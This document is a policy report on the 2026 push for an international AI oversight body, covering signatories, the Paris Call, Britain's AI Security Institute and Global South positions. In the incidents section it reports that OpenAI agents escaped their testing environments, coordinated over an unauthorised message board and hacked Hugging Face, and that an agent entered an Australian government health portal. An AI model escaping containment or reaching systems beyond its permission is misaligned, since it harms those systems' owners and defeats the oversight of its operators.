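The leaders' signatures count as endorsements, but none of the leaders committed their country to accept the new body's checks. They did not mention inspectors, the IAEA, or chips and data centres, which are the easiest parts of AI development to count. They also did not propose requiring states to admit inspectors, penalising companies or countries that refuse, or setting a deadline for UN members to finish exploring the idea.

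### Who signed

The launch list has 22 names on it.

| Country or institution | Signatory |
|---|---|
| Australia | Anthony Albanese, prime minister |
| Bahrain | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani, foreign minister |
| Canada | Mark Carney, prime minister |
| Denmark | Mette Frederiksen, prime minister |
| Estonia | Kristen Michal, prime minister |
| European Commission | Ursula von der Leyen, president |
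| Finland | Alexander Stubb, president, and Petteri Orpo, prime minister |
| Germany | Friedrich Merz, chancellor |
| Iceland | Kristrún Frostadóttir, prime minister |
| Ireland | Micheál Martin, prime minister |
| Kazakhstan | Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, president |
| Kenya | William Ruto, president |
| Latvia | Edgars Rinkēvičs, president |
| Moldova | Maia Sandu, president |
| Netherlands | Rob Jetten, prime minister |
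| Norway | Jonas Gahr Støre, prime minister |
| Singapore | Lawrence Wong, prime minister |
| South Africa | Cyril Ramaphosa, president |
| Spain | Pedro Sánchez, prime minister |
| Türkiye | Hakan Fidan, foreign minister |
| United Arab Emirates | Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, deputy prime minister and foreign minister |

Press reports disagree about how many countries signed. Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries, including von der Leyen. A day later Stanciuc reported 21 countries plus the Commission, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) also put the number at 21. The Canadian Press, in BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026), counted 20. Most likely, 21 national leaders signed and two of them are Finnish, which would make 20 countries. Another country may also have joined overnight,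 but the list cannot confirm this because it does not date the signatures. The leaders left the text open for others to endorse, but press reports on the follow-up in November named no new signatory.

Eleven of the twenty countries are European, and two more, Canada and Australia, are close partners of Europe. The other seven are Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Their signatures make it harder to dismiss the call as a European project, although the launch list included nobody from Latin America or the Caribbean.

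The leaders offered these countries something in return. They said that tighter oversight should not widen the gap between countries in how much they benefit from AI, and they asked governments to spread scientific capacity and trusted evaluation to every region. This resembles the bargain in the NPT but is much looser, because countries without frontier AI give up nothing by signing and nobody has promised them money or technology.

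The call was a clear change of position for some signatories. Denmark, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates had spoken in the Council debates without asking for a new body. The UAE had warned against overregulation in 2023, but three years later its foreign minister signed a text that included the word "mandatory".

BNN Bloomberg reported that Carney had recently spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and which coordinates national financial regulators. That board makes recommendations and reviews whether its members follow them, but it does not send inspectors into banks. If Carney has the same design in mind, Canada's preferred institution would rely on national regulators to do the checking, much as Stubb's explanation implies.

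### The incidents behind the call

The leaders' description of the incidents that worried them closely fits an event of July 2026, though they did not name any incidents. A swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source models. The UN's scientific panel set out the details just as the General Assembly opened, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

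More pre-deployment testing, the leaders' first demand, would not by itself have prevented the hack, because the agents escaped during testing. Careless testing of a capable system is also dangerous. Independent evaluators might have helped if they had been able to examine the test set-up and try to break out of it. To do that, they would need access to a company's internal systems, which is much more than a preview of the finished model.

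The other incident became public two days after the launch. Albanese told reporters in New York that in June an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached public and non-public files, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Australia's signals intelligence agency was helping to establish what had happened and which other government systems were affected. Albanese said nobody believed the agent had reached personal information, and that there was no sign of a wider breach at the agency that runs the portal.

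*OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that OpenAI informed the Australian government of the breach on 10 September. Albanese signed the call eleven days later, two days before the public learned of the breach. The other signatories may not have known about it, so it can explain Australia's signature better than theirs.

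Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the breach "relatively minor" because the files held aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The government was angry about the delay in disclosure. Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", and OpenAI had taken nearly three months to disclose it, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

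OpenAI gave a different account of the timing. According to Compton (2026), in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, the company told reporters that it had notified officials after discovering the activity and had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The policy implications depend on when OpenAI discovered the activity. If it knew in June and waited, Australia would have learned of it much sooner under a rule with a short deadline for reporting incidents. If it noticed only in September, a reporting rule would have changed nothing, and the company needed better monitoring of its own agents. The signatories asked for shared reporting of serious incidents but set no deadline.

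In Australia's first response, Albanese announced a national taskforce to investigate whether anyone had broken Australian law and whether existing laws suit AI of this kind. A country can do this without an international institution, though a national taskforce may find it hard to get records from a company in San Francisco.

### The case the leaders made

Five days before the launch, Støre told NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms manufacturers had announced that they were losing control of their products. He was referring to leaders of the largest American AI companies who had been warning about developments in their own firms, namely Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). More than a thousand AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to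 slow down. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

The comparison with arms makers is a good reason to act, but it is less useful for deciding how, because arms makers answer to the government of the country where they operate. Norway can regulate a Norwegian arms factory but has no such authority over an AI laboratory in California. Støre could only telephone his colleagues abroad, which he said he was doing.

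A sceptic could object that executives gain from describing their products as dangerously powerful. The incidents gave the signatories a partial answer that did not depend on forecasts. An agent made by an American company had entered a government's computers on the other side of the world, even if it did little damage.

Støre wanted the most advanced models to develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them, but he did not ask for a halt. He argued that managing the risks takes political action as well as responsible companies. Stubb said that humans should be in the driver's seat. He listed three choices and preferred cooperating to competing or a third option. The third option is withdrawing in the Finnish press release, but Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen quote him in Norwegian as saying that it is slowing development down. The difference may only be due to translation, but it leaves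 unclear whether Stubb thinks a slowdown is compatible with the cooperation he wants.

The Finnish press release also cited Guterres, who had just named uncontrolled AI as one of three existential threats to humanity. His standing may have helped the initiators approach governments outside Europe. AI was already a common subject at the UN. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that month's general debate, up from five statements four years earlier.

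Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation, said a small country would take this to the UN because a few companies in a few countries conduct frontier research, while the consequences are global. Norway's own laws cannot reach most of these companies, and an international body might at least tell its government what they are doing.

Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, was more guarded. He said his government was "absolutely advocating alongside our partners" for regulation on AI safety. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading those efforts, he suggested that it was not, so some signatories are evidently putting in less effort than the two initiators.

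### Objections and the initiators' replies

The countries with the laboratories did not sign. Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India all stayed out. On 22 September Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Without the leading states, the signatories can design an institution but cannot give it access to the most important laboratories.

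On the day of the launch, Norwegian radio asked Micaelsen what an appeal changes. He conceded that it was a fair question, but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political tool it has. That is a good reason to make the appeal, but it doesn't suggest the appeal will succeed.

The signatories have some influence. The Netherlands is home to the chip-machine maker ASML, and von der Leyen heads the European Commission, the executive of the EU market, where AI companies want to sell. The group could therefore attach conditions to hardware or to sales, though a Dutch government that tried would face heavy American pressure. The leaders did not propose any such conditions, so their call relies on persuasion.

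The soft wording is harder to defend on its merits, although there are plausible reasons for it. On 16 September, Støre was still describing his calls to colleagues as a search for a political answer, and the text came out on 21 September with the support of twenty countries. If leaders settled it in those few days, they had no time to negotiate inspection rights. A text that Germany, Kazakhstan and Bahrain can all sign within a week is also bound to be vague about who may inspect whom. The short notice might also explain why some countries did not sign.

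The IAEA's gradual growth also gives the initiators some support, but the signatories of 2026 are at an earlier stage than the comparison suggests. They began by asking to explore an organisation, whereas the IAEA's founders began with a statute that set one up with staff and a budget.

### What followed by December 2026

Norway made the first definite plan. On 6 November, at a ministerial meeting in Copenhagen, Micaelsen announced that the safety of frontier AI would be Norway's top priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. His ministry said Norway would use the position to follow up the call, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries signed the call at its launch, so an early test is whether Norway can persuade Sweden and Lithuania to join.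 The forum is too small to found a UN institution, but its members could agree on a common proposal.

Finland also joined the Paris Call of 9 November, a set of pledges by governments and companies on testing models and sharing warnings (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026).

The idea reached a wider group of countries on 23 November, when Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This was almost certainly the Nordic initiative. Finland's transport and communications ministry, at least, saw the summit as a success for that initiative, and its minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the call, according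 to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

At the close of the summit, Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", according to the UN News report in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted states to develop it within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

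Guterres gave a deadline, which Støre and Stubb had not done. But the elements of the framework that UN News listed include neither a new institution nor verification. "Independent oversight" could develop into verification, or it could mean a panel that reads what companies choose to publish. Guterres's successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

The summit's most concrete proposals were about building AI capacity. Participants suggested that governments, companies and philanthropies pay for shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. The closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, called for more investment in AI in the Global South. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. Such governments may reasonably want trained people and computers before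 they spend time designing an inspectorate, and without trained people they could not judge an inspector's report.

None of these announcements came with a draft statute for the institution, a working group to write one, money to run it or a country offering to host it.

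## Governments that prefer national testing institutes and shared standards

Some governments have put their effort into national testing institutes and common tests and standards instead of an international inspectorate. Britain leads this group, and Japan and South Korea have taken a similar approach. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body founded in 2023, tests frontier models before their release. It has staff, money and working relationships with leading American developers, but no legal right to see their models. None of the three governments was on the launch list of the September 2026 call, but none spoke against an international agency in the Security Council debates.

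### The case for institutes

The best argument for institutes is that developers already give them access to their models. AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public because of its hacking skill, and published an evaluation that month showing that the model could exploit security weaknesses. AISI needed only Anthropic's permission to do this, whereas states would have had to agree on a statute, ratify it and hire staff before an international inspectorate could have done the same.

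Speed matters because the models change quickly. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said in a statement to Parliament that AISI had found the length of cybersecurity tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend (*Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan 2026). The NPT entered into force about twenty months after it opened for signature, and states had spent years negotiating it before that. At the rate AISI found, the tasks would become sixteen times longer in twenty months.

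Testers also get better with practice. Jack Clark of Anthropic told the Security Council in 2023 that regulation had to start with the ability to evaluate a system. An institute builds that ability whether or not governments agree on a treaty. Money spent on institutes would not be wasted if an agency followed, because the agency would need people with the same skills. Belfield's proposed AI agency would grow out of the national institutes, and Stubb's explanation of the September call also seems to leave the checking to others.

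Common standards could also save work. If institutes run the same tests and trust one another's results, a developer does not have to open its model to each country separately, and a country without testers can use other countries' findings. The institutes can work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the EU, Britain, Kenya, Japan and, "on paper", the United States, according to *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), by the London research institute Chatham House. Chatham House calls the network loose and says it was not designed for political action, but thinks middle powers could use it to share information about threats and support cross-border rapid response teams.

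All of this depends on developers continuing to say yes.

### Britain, from Sunak to Burnham

Britain's first reported reaction to a proposed agency came in June 2023, when Guterres first spoke in favour of one. SBS's *There are growing calls for a global AI watchdog* reported that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, also supported the idea and wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. The article did not quote Sunak or explain what powers he had in mind, so it is weak evidence that he endorsed an agency. Sunak left behind a national institute, which a later Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, called "a global asset".

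The Mythos evaluation made AISI useful in diplomacy. In late April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. She said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers", naming France, Germany and Canada, and would publish best practice on evaluating models when the institutes met in July. Reuters reported that she also defended Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, where five companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. That relationship appears to limit what Britain can ask for, because AISI's testers rely on American companies whose government rejects international control.

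In July Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, compared AI with the atomic bomb. She thought it might become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade" and recalled the nuclear agreements that followed Hiroshima, according to The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026). The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules* reported that she expected less from Washington, which she saw giving up its old role as a global referee. If she was right, Britain would have to look elsewhere for partners, most obviously among middle powers.

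Two months later, 20 countries offered Britain such a partnership, but it did not sign. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that on 22 September, the day after the launch, the government was under pressure at home to sign. That day Burnham, by then prime minister, told the General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" and seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to do so. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* noted that Trump had promised in the same hall a few hours earlier to resist attempts to rein in the technology.

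Britain may have stayed out because it wants to mediate between Washington, Beijing and everyone else, which gives it a reason not to sign one group's text first. This is an inference from Burnham's speech, not an official explanation. Ministers may also have lacked an agreed position. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

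Burnham wanted standards to secure the "transparency and access" that governments need, according to a Danish report, B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). That is more than standards usually provide, but he did not say whether a company could refuse access.

Burnham went further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, where senior MPs question the prime minister. AISI had just written to him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them. He proposed four principles for international agreement: human control, transparency, independent verification, and AI as a force for good. He said independent experts should be able to check whether developers manage the risks, and might be "embedded within the AI labs". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026)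 contains the transcript.

Experts who work inside a laboratory would see far more than testers who receive a nearly finished model, including how the company uses a model internally. But Burnham's office published a milder version the same day. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says independent experts "can check" that developers are managing the risks, but it does not mention verification or embedding experts in laboratories. The text may only have been shortened for the press, but other governments will want to know which version Britain will bring to the G20.

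Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the presidency, and has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami. The government will not announce its full priorities until after the summit, according to a written answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency for this, but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, so Burnham will have the audience that Støre and Stubb lacked. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the compact.

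Britain counts as hedging because its prime minister has asked for independent verification but did not say in these statements that an international body should do it.

The British and Nordic plans need not compete. On 12 November Narayan and his Norwegian counterpart, Torgeir Micaelsen, agreed that AISI and its partner AI Norway would share testing methods. They also agreed to look for ways their countries' international initiatives could reinforce each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement is not legally binding and does not list an international agency among its areas of cooperation.

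### Japan and South Korea

As chair of the Group of Seven in 2023, Japan started the Hiroshima process, which produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In December 2024, Japan asked the Security Council for "interoperability among different AI governance frameworks". Under interoperability, each country keeps its own rules and makes them compatible with those of other countries. A central inspector would then have no single set of rules to enforce, although it could help testing institutes compare their results.

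South Korea hosted the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies made voluntary promises known as the Frontier Safety Commitments. In the Security Council, it warned about loss of control and asked for common norms, but did not say that anyone should inspect developers.

Japan and South Korea both founded safety institutes in 2024 and joined the international network of institutes at its start. Both count as hedging because they proposed something weaker than an agency without opposing one. Their support would matter more to an agency than that of most countries. South Korea is a leading maker of memory chips and Japan supplies chipmaking machines and materials, so a body that tracked AI hardware would benefit from having both as members.

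Japan has since moved slightly closer by signing the Paris Call. South Korea had not signed it when the Dutch government published the list of signatories on 10 November.

### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting's declaration sets out the institutes' approach more fully than any British statement does, and some of the companies that would be tested signed it.

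The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, which included six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI were among the companies on both lists. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, appears only on the first, for no stated reason. The first list also named four civil society groups, including LawZero, which Bengio founded.

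The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The first of the signatories' three main commitments is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want shared technical standards and tools that keep up with the models, especially for the risks of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The institutes' network would help make methods and results comparable and available to more regions. Signatories would publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and set up a public repository that might include testing protocols and stress-test results.

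This would let ministries in small countries, even those without a single AI specialist, look up how several models did on the same test, which they can't do today. But the most important findings about a dangerous model are often sensitive, and nobody promised to share those with countries outside the group doing the testing.

In the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, throughout a model's life. National authorities would oversee this, and independent third parties would do evaluations. This amounts to verification at the national level, because somebody outside the company would check compliance with a standard. It also requires a competent authority to exist. Britain signed, but it has no legislative framework for frontier AI and AISI is not a regulator, so it is unclear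 whose standards a developer in London would now have to meet.

Developers are more cautious in their own promises. They say they will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already gives AISI access on its own terms can keep this promise without changing anything. They make a firmer promise to have ways of shutting a model down, during training and internal use as well as after release. They acknowledge that users may strip the safeguards out of open models, but they offer no remedy.

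The third commitment is to share warnings. Signatories want companies and governments to classify incidents in the same way and to report serious ones promptly, including early signs of harm. Policy makers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will also explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reporting. This is the closest the declaration comes to proposing a new international body, though the mechanism could be something modest, such as a mailing list.

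#### A late mention of verification

The declaration mentions verification once, and only in some versions. In the text on the Canadian prime minister's website, the signatories agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. In the host's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and in the Dutch one, that list ends with "and verification". Canada's page also lists fewer governments, so Canada may have published an earlier draft, and "verification" may have been a late addition.

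Britain and Japan have signed a text that calls verification urgent, which is new for both, but they have not endorsed an international body to do it. The text mentions verification in the introduction, where the signatories describe what they agree on, but none of the commitments that follow addresses it. The signatories do not say who would verify what.

### The Paris Call beside the September call

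Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the Paris declaration and the September call, seven weeks apart. The table compares the two texts, using the version of the call that the President of Finland published.

| Subject | September call | Paris Call | Stronger text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | "mandatory pre-deployment testing" | Developers support evaluation "where appropriate" | September |
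| Evaluators' access | "sufficient access to assess risks" | Whatever fits "existing practices and arrangements" | September |
| Training and internal use | No specific demand | Developers can shut models down; national standards apply throughout a model's life | Paris |
| Standards | Governments work towards common ones | Common framework, with compliance under national oversight | Paris |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious ones | Common classification, timely warnings, protection for whistleblowers | Paris |
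| Verification | A new institution would "enable" it | Urgent, but nobody has the task | September |
| New institution | UN members explore creating one | Signatories explore a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents | September |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when models cross them | None | September |
| Companies that signed | None | Nine or ten | Paris |

In September, leaders made demands that companies had not agreed to, and in Paris the companies agreed to less. The drafting history is not public, so it is unclear whether the companies' presence weakened the wording on testing and access. The phrase "existing practices and arrangements" looks like something a company would add, but governments that depend on American models also had their own reasons to ask for little.

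The Paris text covers models that a company uses only internally, which the September call left out. In Paris, developers accepted that safety measures also apply during training and internal use. AISI described to Burnham the risks of companies using AI to build their next models, and for those risks, safety measures at these earlier stages may matter more than a test just before launch.

The five governments that signed both did not abandon the September call. The Paris signatories list it among the efforts that their own builds on. A government can reasonably want cooperation between institutes now and an international institution later. The danger is that governments use the cooperation as an excuse to postpone the institution, since a minister can now answer any question about verification by citing Paris.

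According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked effective means of enforcement. Stanciuc also noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, an evaluator can report that a model is very good at hacking, but there is no agreement on what should happen next. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they could work without the two leading countries.

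### When a developer refuses

If a developer refuses AISI access to a model, the institute can ask again, tell ministers, or publicize the refusal in the hope that embarrassment will change the developer's mind. It can also wait and test the released version, but that is too late to prevent harm, and it would not have been possible with Mythos, which Anthropic did not release to the public.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised AISI but concluded that goodwill is not enough. Under voluntary arrangements, a company may release a model before AISI has seen it, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when the institute disputes its view of a model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory power to see a model, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power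 to stop a release.

Disputes over safety deserve more attention, because even an institute with perfect access can only produce findings. If AISI thought a model was unsafe and its developer disagreed, the developer could still release it, because no British law on frontier AI would prevent the release.

Mythos is the clearest example of developers deciding who can use a model. Anthropic gave access to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations. The US government and AISI also had access. According to Chatham House, the EU received an offer only after talks, and most other governments got nothing. Anthropic had a sound reason to restrict a model that could break into computers, but a private company still decided which countries could examine a threat to their own networks. The rest had to rely on what Britain chose to publish.

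The same episode supports the British approach. Britain has no AI law but tested the model in April, while the EU, which has one, was still negotiating. AISI's skill and its existing relationship with Anthropic probably explain the difference better than the absence of a law, so a government that starts an institute now can't count on the same access.

Evaluators can also face limits after a test, when they want to publish. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. He did not name the evaluator, and the exchange does not include Anthropic's account. Companies can have good reasons to redact, such as keeping a weakness from attackers, but readers cannot tell whether the company removed a security risk or an embarrassment. Burnham did not answer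 Byrne directly, but said that the laboratories themselves were becoming worried and that some people there wanted governments to intervene.

None of these cases is a flat refusal to give an institute access, and the government relies on that record in replying to its critics. On 3 December the Foreign Office told an MP that AISI is on good terms with Anthropic and other developers, and that it still tests "the world's most capable models" before release. The answer, in UK Parliament's *USA: Anthropic* (2026), does not specify how long the testers get or how much they see, so it could describe either two weeks with a finished model or six months inside the laboratory.

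Some of the doubts come from the testers and their minister. AISI warned in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Narayan had said in September that testing was not enough and that countries had to harden their defences (Stan, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, 2026). AISI was also among the organisations that reported incidents that summer in which AI agents took serious actions their operators had not intended. It deserves credit for reporting its own incident, but public testers evidently need safeguards too. These warnings would apply equally to an international agency's inspectors, who would have to use the same imperfect tests.

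The obvious remedy for refusal is a law that gives AISI a right of access. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. On the same question, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in early December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026).

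Reynolds has a point about bargaining power, because companies based in the United States and China make most of the strongest models and could delay or skip a British release if they disliked the terms. But his argument undermines the case for relying on goodwill, because developers that might leave the British market to avoid compulsory testing might also stop cooperating with voluntary tests once the results start to cost them money.

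His objection is also weaker if many countries act together. A developer willing to skip Britain would find it much harder to skip Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Canada at once. These governments could pass matching laws that give each national institute a right of access, without founding an agency. The business committee wants Britain to legislate at home and pursue an international convention on AI safety. Alongside its report, it asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure one during its G20 presidency in 2027.

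## Governments that put access and sovereignty first

Jonathan Reynolds worries that a British AI law could cut his country off from the newest models. Many governments in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Gulf have a stronger version of that fear, and expect more harm from having too little AI, or from having it only on another country's terms, than from a model that escapes control. These governments will want to know whether an inspectorate would protect them or hold them back.

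India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan are particularly important among these states. None of the seven was on the launch list of the September 2026 call, and none had signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security when the Dutch government listed its signatories on 10 November. But at Britain's AI summit in November 2023, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

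### The July dialogue and the September debate

The General Assembly limited the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, to civilian uses of AI. Its subjects include safety, as well as open-source models and gaps in countries' capacity, which matter more to countries that build little AI themselves. The dialogue leads to a summary by its two co-chairs, so it could not have created an inspectorate even if many governments had wanted one. For the 111 countries that Guterres said were new to such discussions, it was mainly an introduction.

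*Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) cites a UN count from November, according to which 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in September. That was slightly more than the 128 counted earlier and up from three in 2017. The UN's summary, quoted by the Center on International Cooperation, lists control, accountability and equitable access as the main issues.

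Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, argued most sharply for access, saying the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). He objected to his region supplying the water, energy and land while foreign companies keep most of the profit. Laos wanted AI to respect national development priorities, and Cameroon linked technology access to reform of the international financial system.

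Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, raised both fears, warning that badly governed AI could expose critical systems and leave developing countries "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere". He thought national laws could not regulate a technology that crosses every border. His argument supports international rules, provided that countries like his help to write them.

Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, also objected to the concentration of power in AI, saying that companies in only two countries held most of the world's AI patents. He asked for common safety requirements for the most capable models, while India argued that more countries should build their own.

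### Where the seven governments stand

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly on 26 September that "we believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" (IANS, *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN*, 2026). He meant that countries should decide for themselves which models to develop and how to use them. A few days earlier, he told a meeting of developing countries that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026). He also urged countries to "not accept or legitimise" chokepoints in supply chains, finance or connectivity (The New Indian Express, *Global South in front row of global crisis, back row of decision-making*, 2026). Belfield's proposal to refuse advanced chips to states without a certified regime would use such a chokepoint.

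None of this amounts to rejecting international oversight. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global compact on AI with human oversight and safety built into the design. He said systems affecting human life, security or public trust should be auditable, but did not propose an international body to audit them, so India counts as hedging. A national auditor would fit both Modi's compact and Jaishankar's insistence on national choice.

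Brazil wants AI governed through the UN. In 2024 its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, asked the General Assembly for intergovernmental governance of AI in which every state has a seat. In September 2026 he and Donald Trump took different positions on regulating AI, according to *Lula x Trump* (Pizarro, 2026), so Brazil's attachment to sovereignty is different from the American dislike of rules. When Lula promised that Brazil "will continue to be a sovereign country" in *President Lula's full speech at the 81st UN General Assembly* (Lula da Silva and Fox, 2026), he was talking about its democracy.

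Brazil told the Security Council in 2023 that AI belonged in the General Assembly. France nevertheless brought frontier AI to the Council on 23 September 2026, for its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Brazil's objection would apply to an agency that reported breaches to the Council, as the IAEA does, but might not apply to one that answered to the General Assembly. Brazil counts as hedging because it has asked for a UN role without supporting or opposing inspection.

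In the General Debate, Saudi Arabia promoted an international network of centres that build AI capacity, and a centre in Riyadh for AI research and ethics. These could train the people an inspectorate would need, but they would have no power to carry out inspections. The Gulf states do not share one position, since Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed the September call.

Pakistan asked the Security Council in 2025 for global standards and "legal guardrails", focusing on military AI. Its defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, warned that AI lowers the threshold for using force, according to the CADE Project's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Legal guardrails are weaker than an agency that checks compliance, so Pakistan also counts as hedging.

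The positions of Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria are less clear. All three signed the ministerial statement from the May 2024 Seoul summit, which supported work on thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. Inspectors could check such thresholds, but signing the statement does not show whether a government wants inspections.

Statements by larger groups of countries are no more precise. In July 2025, the BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, China, Indonesia and South Africa, issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro calling for AI governance centred on the UN, respect for national sovereignty and wider access to the technology. The Group of 77, a UN coalition of more than 130 developing countries, had rejected technological monopolies at its Havana summit in 2023. Neither position rules out an agency. South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to both groups, signed the September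 call.

| Government | What it has supported | Position on an agency |
|---|---|---|
| India | National choice of models; a global compact with auditable systems | Hedged |
| Brazil | Governance through the UN, with a seat for every state | Hedged |
| Saudi Arabia | A network of capacity-building centres | Hedged |
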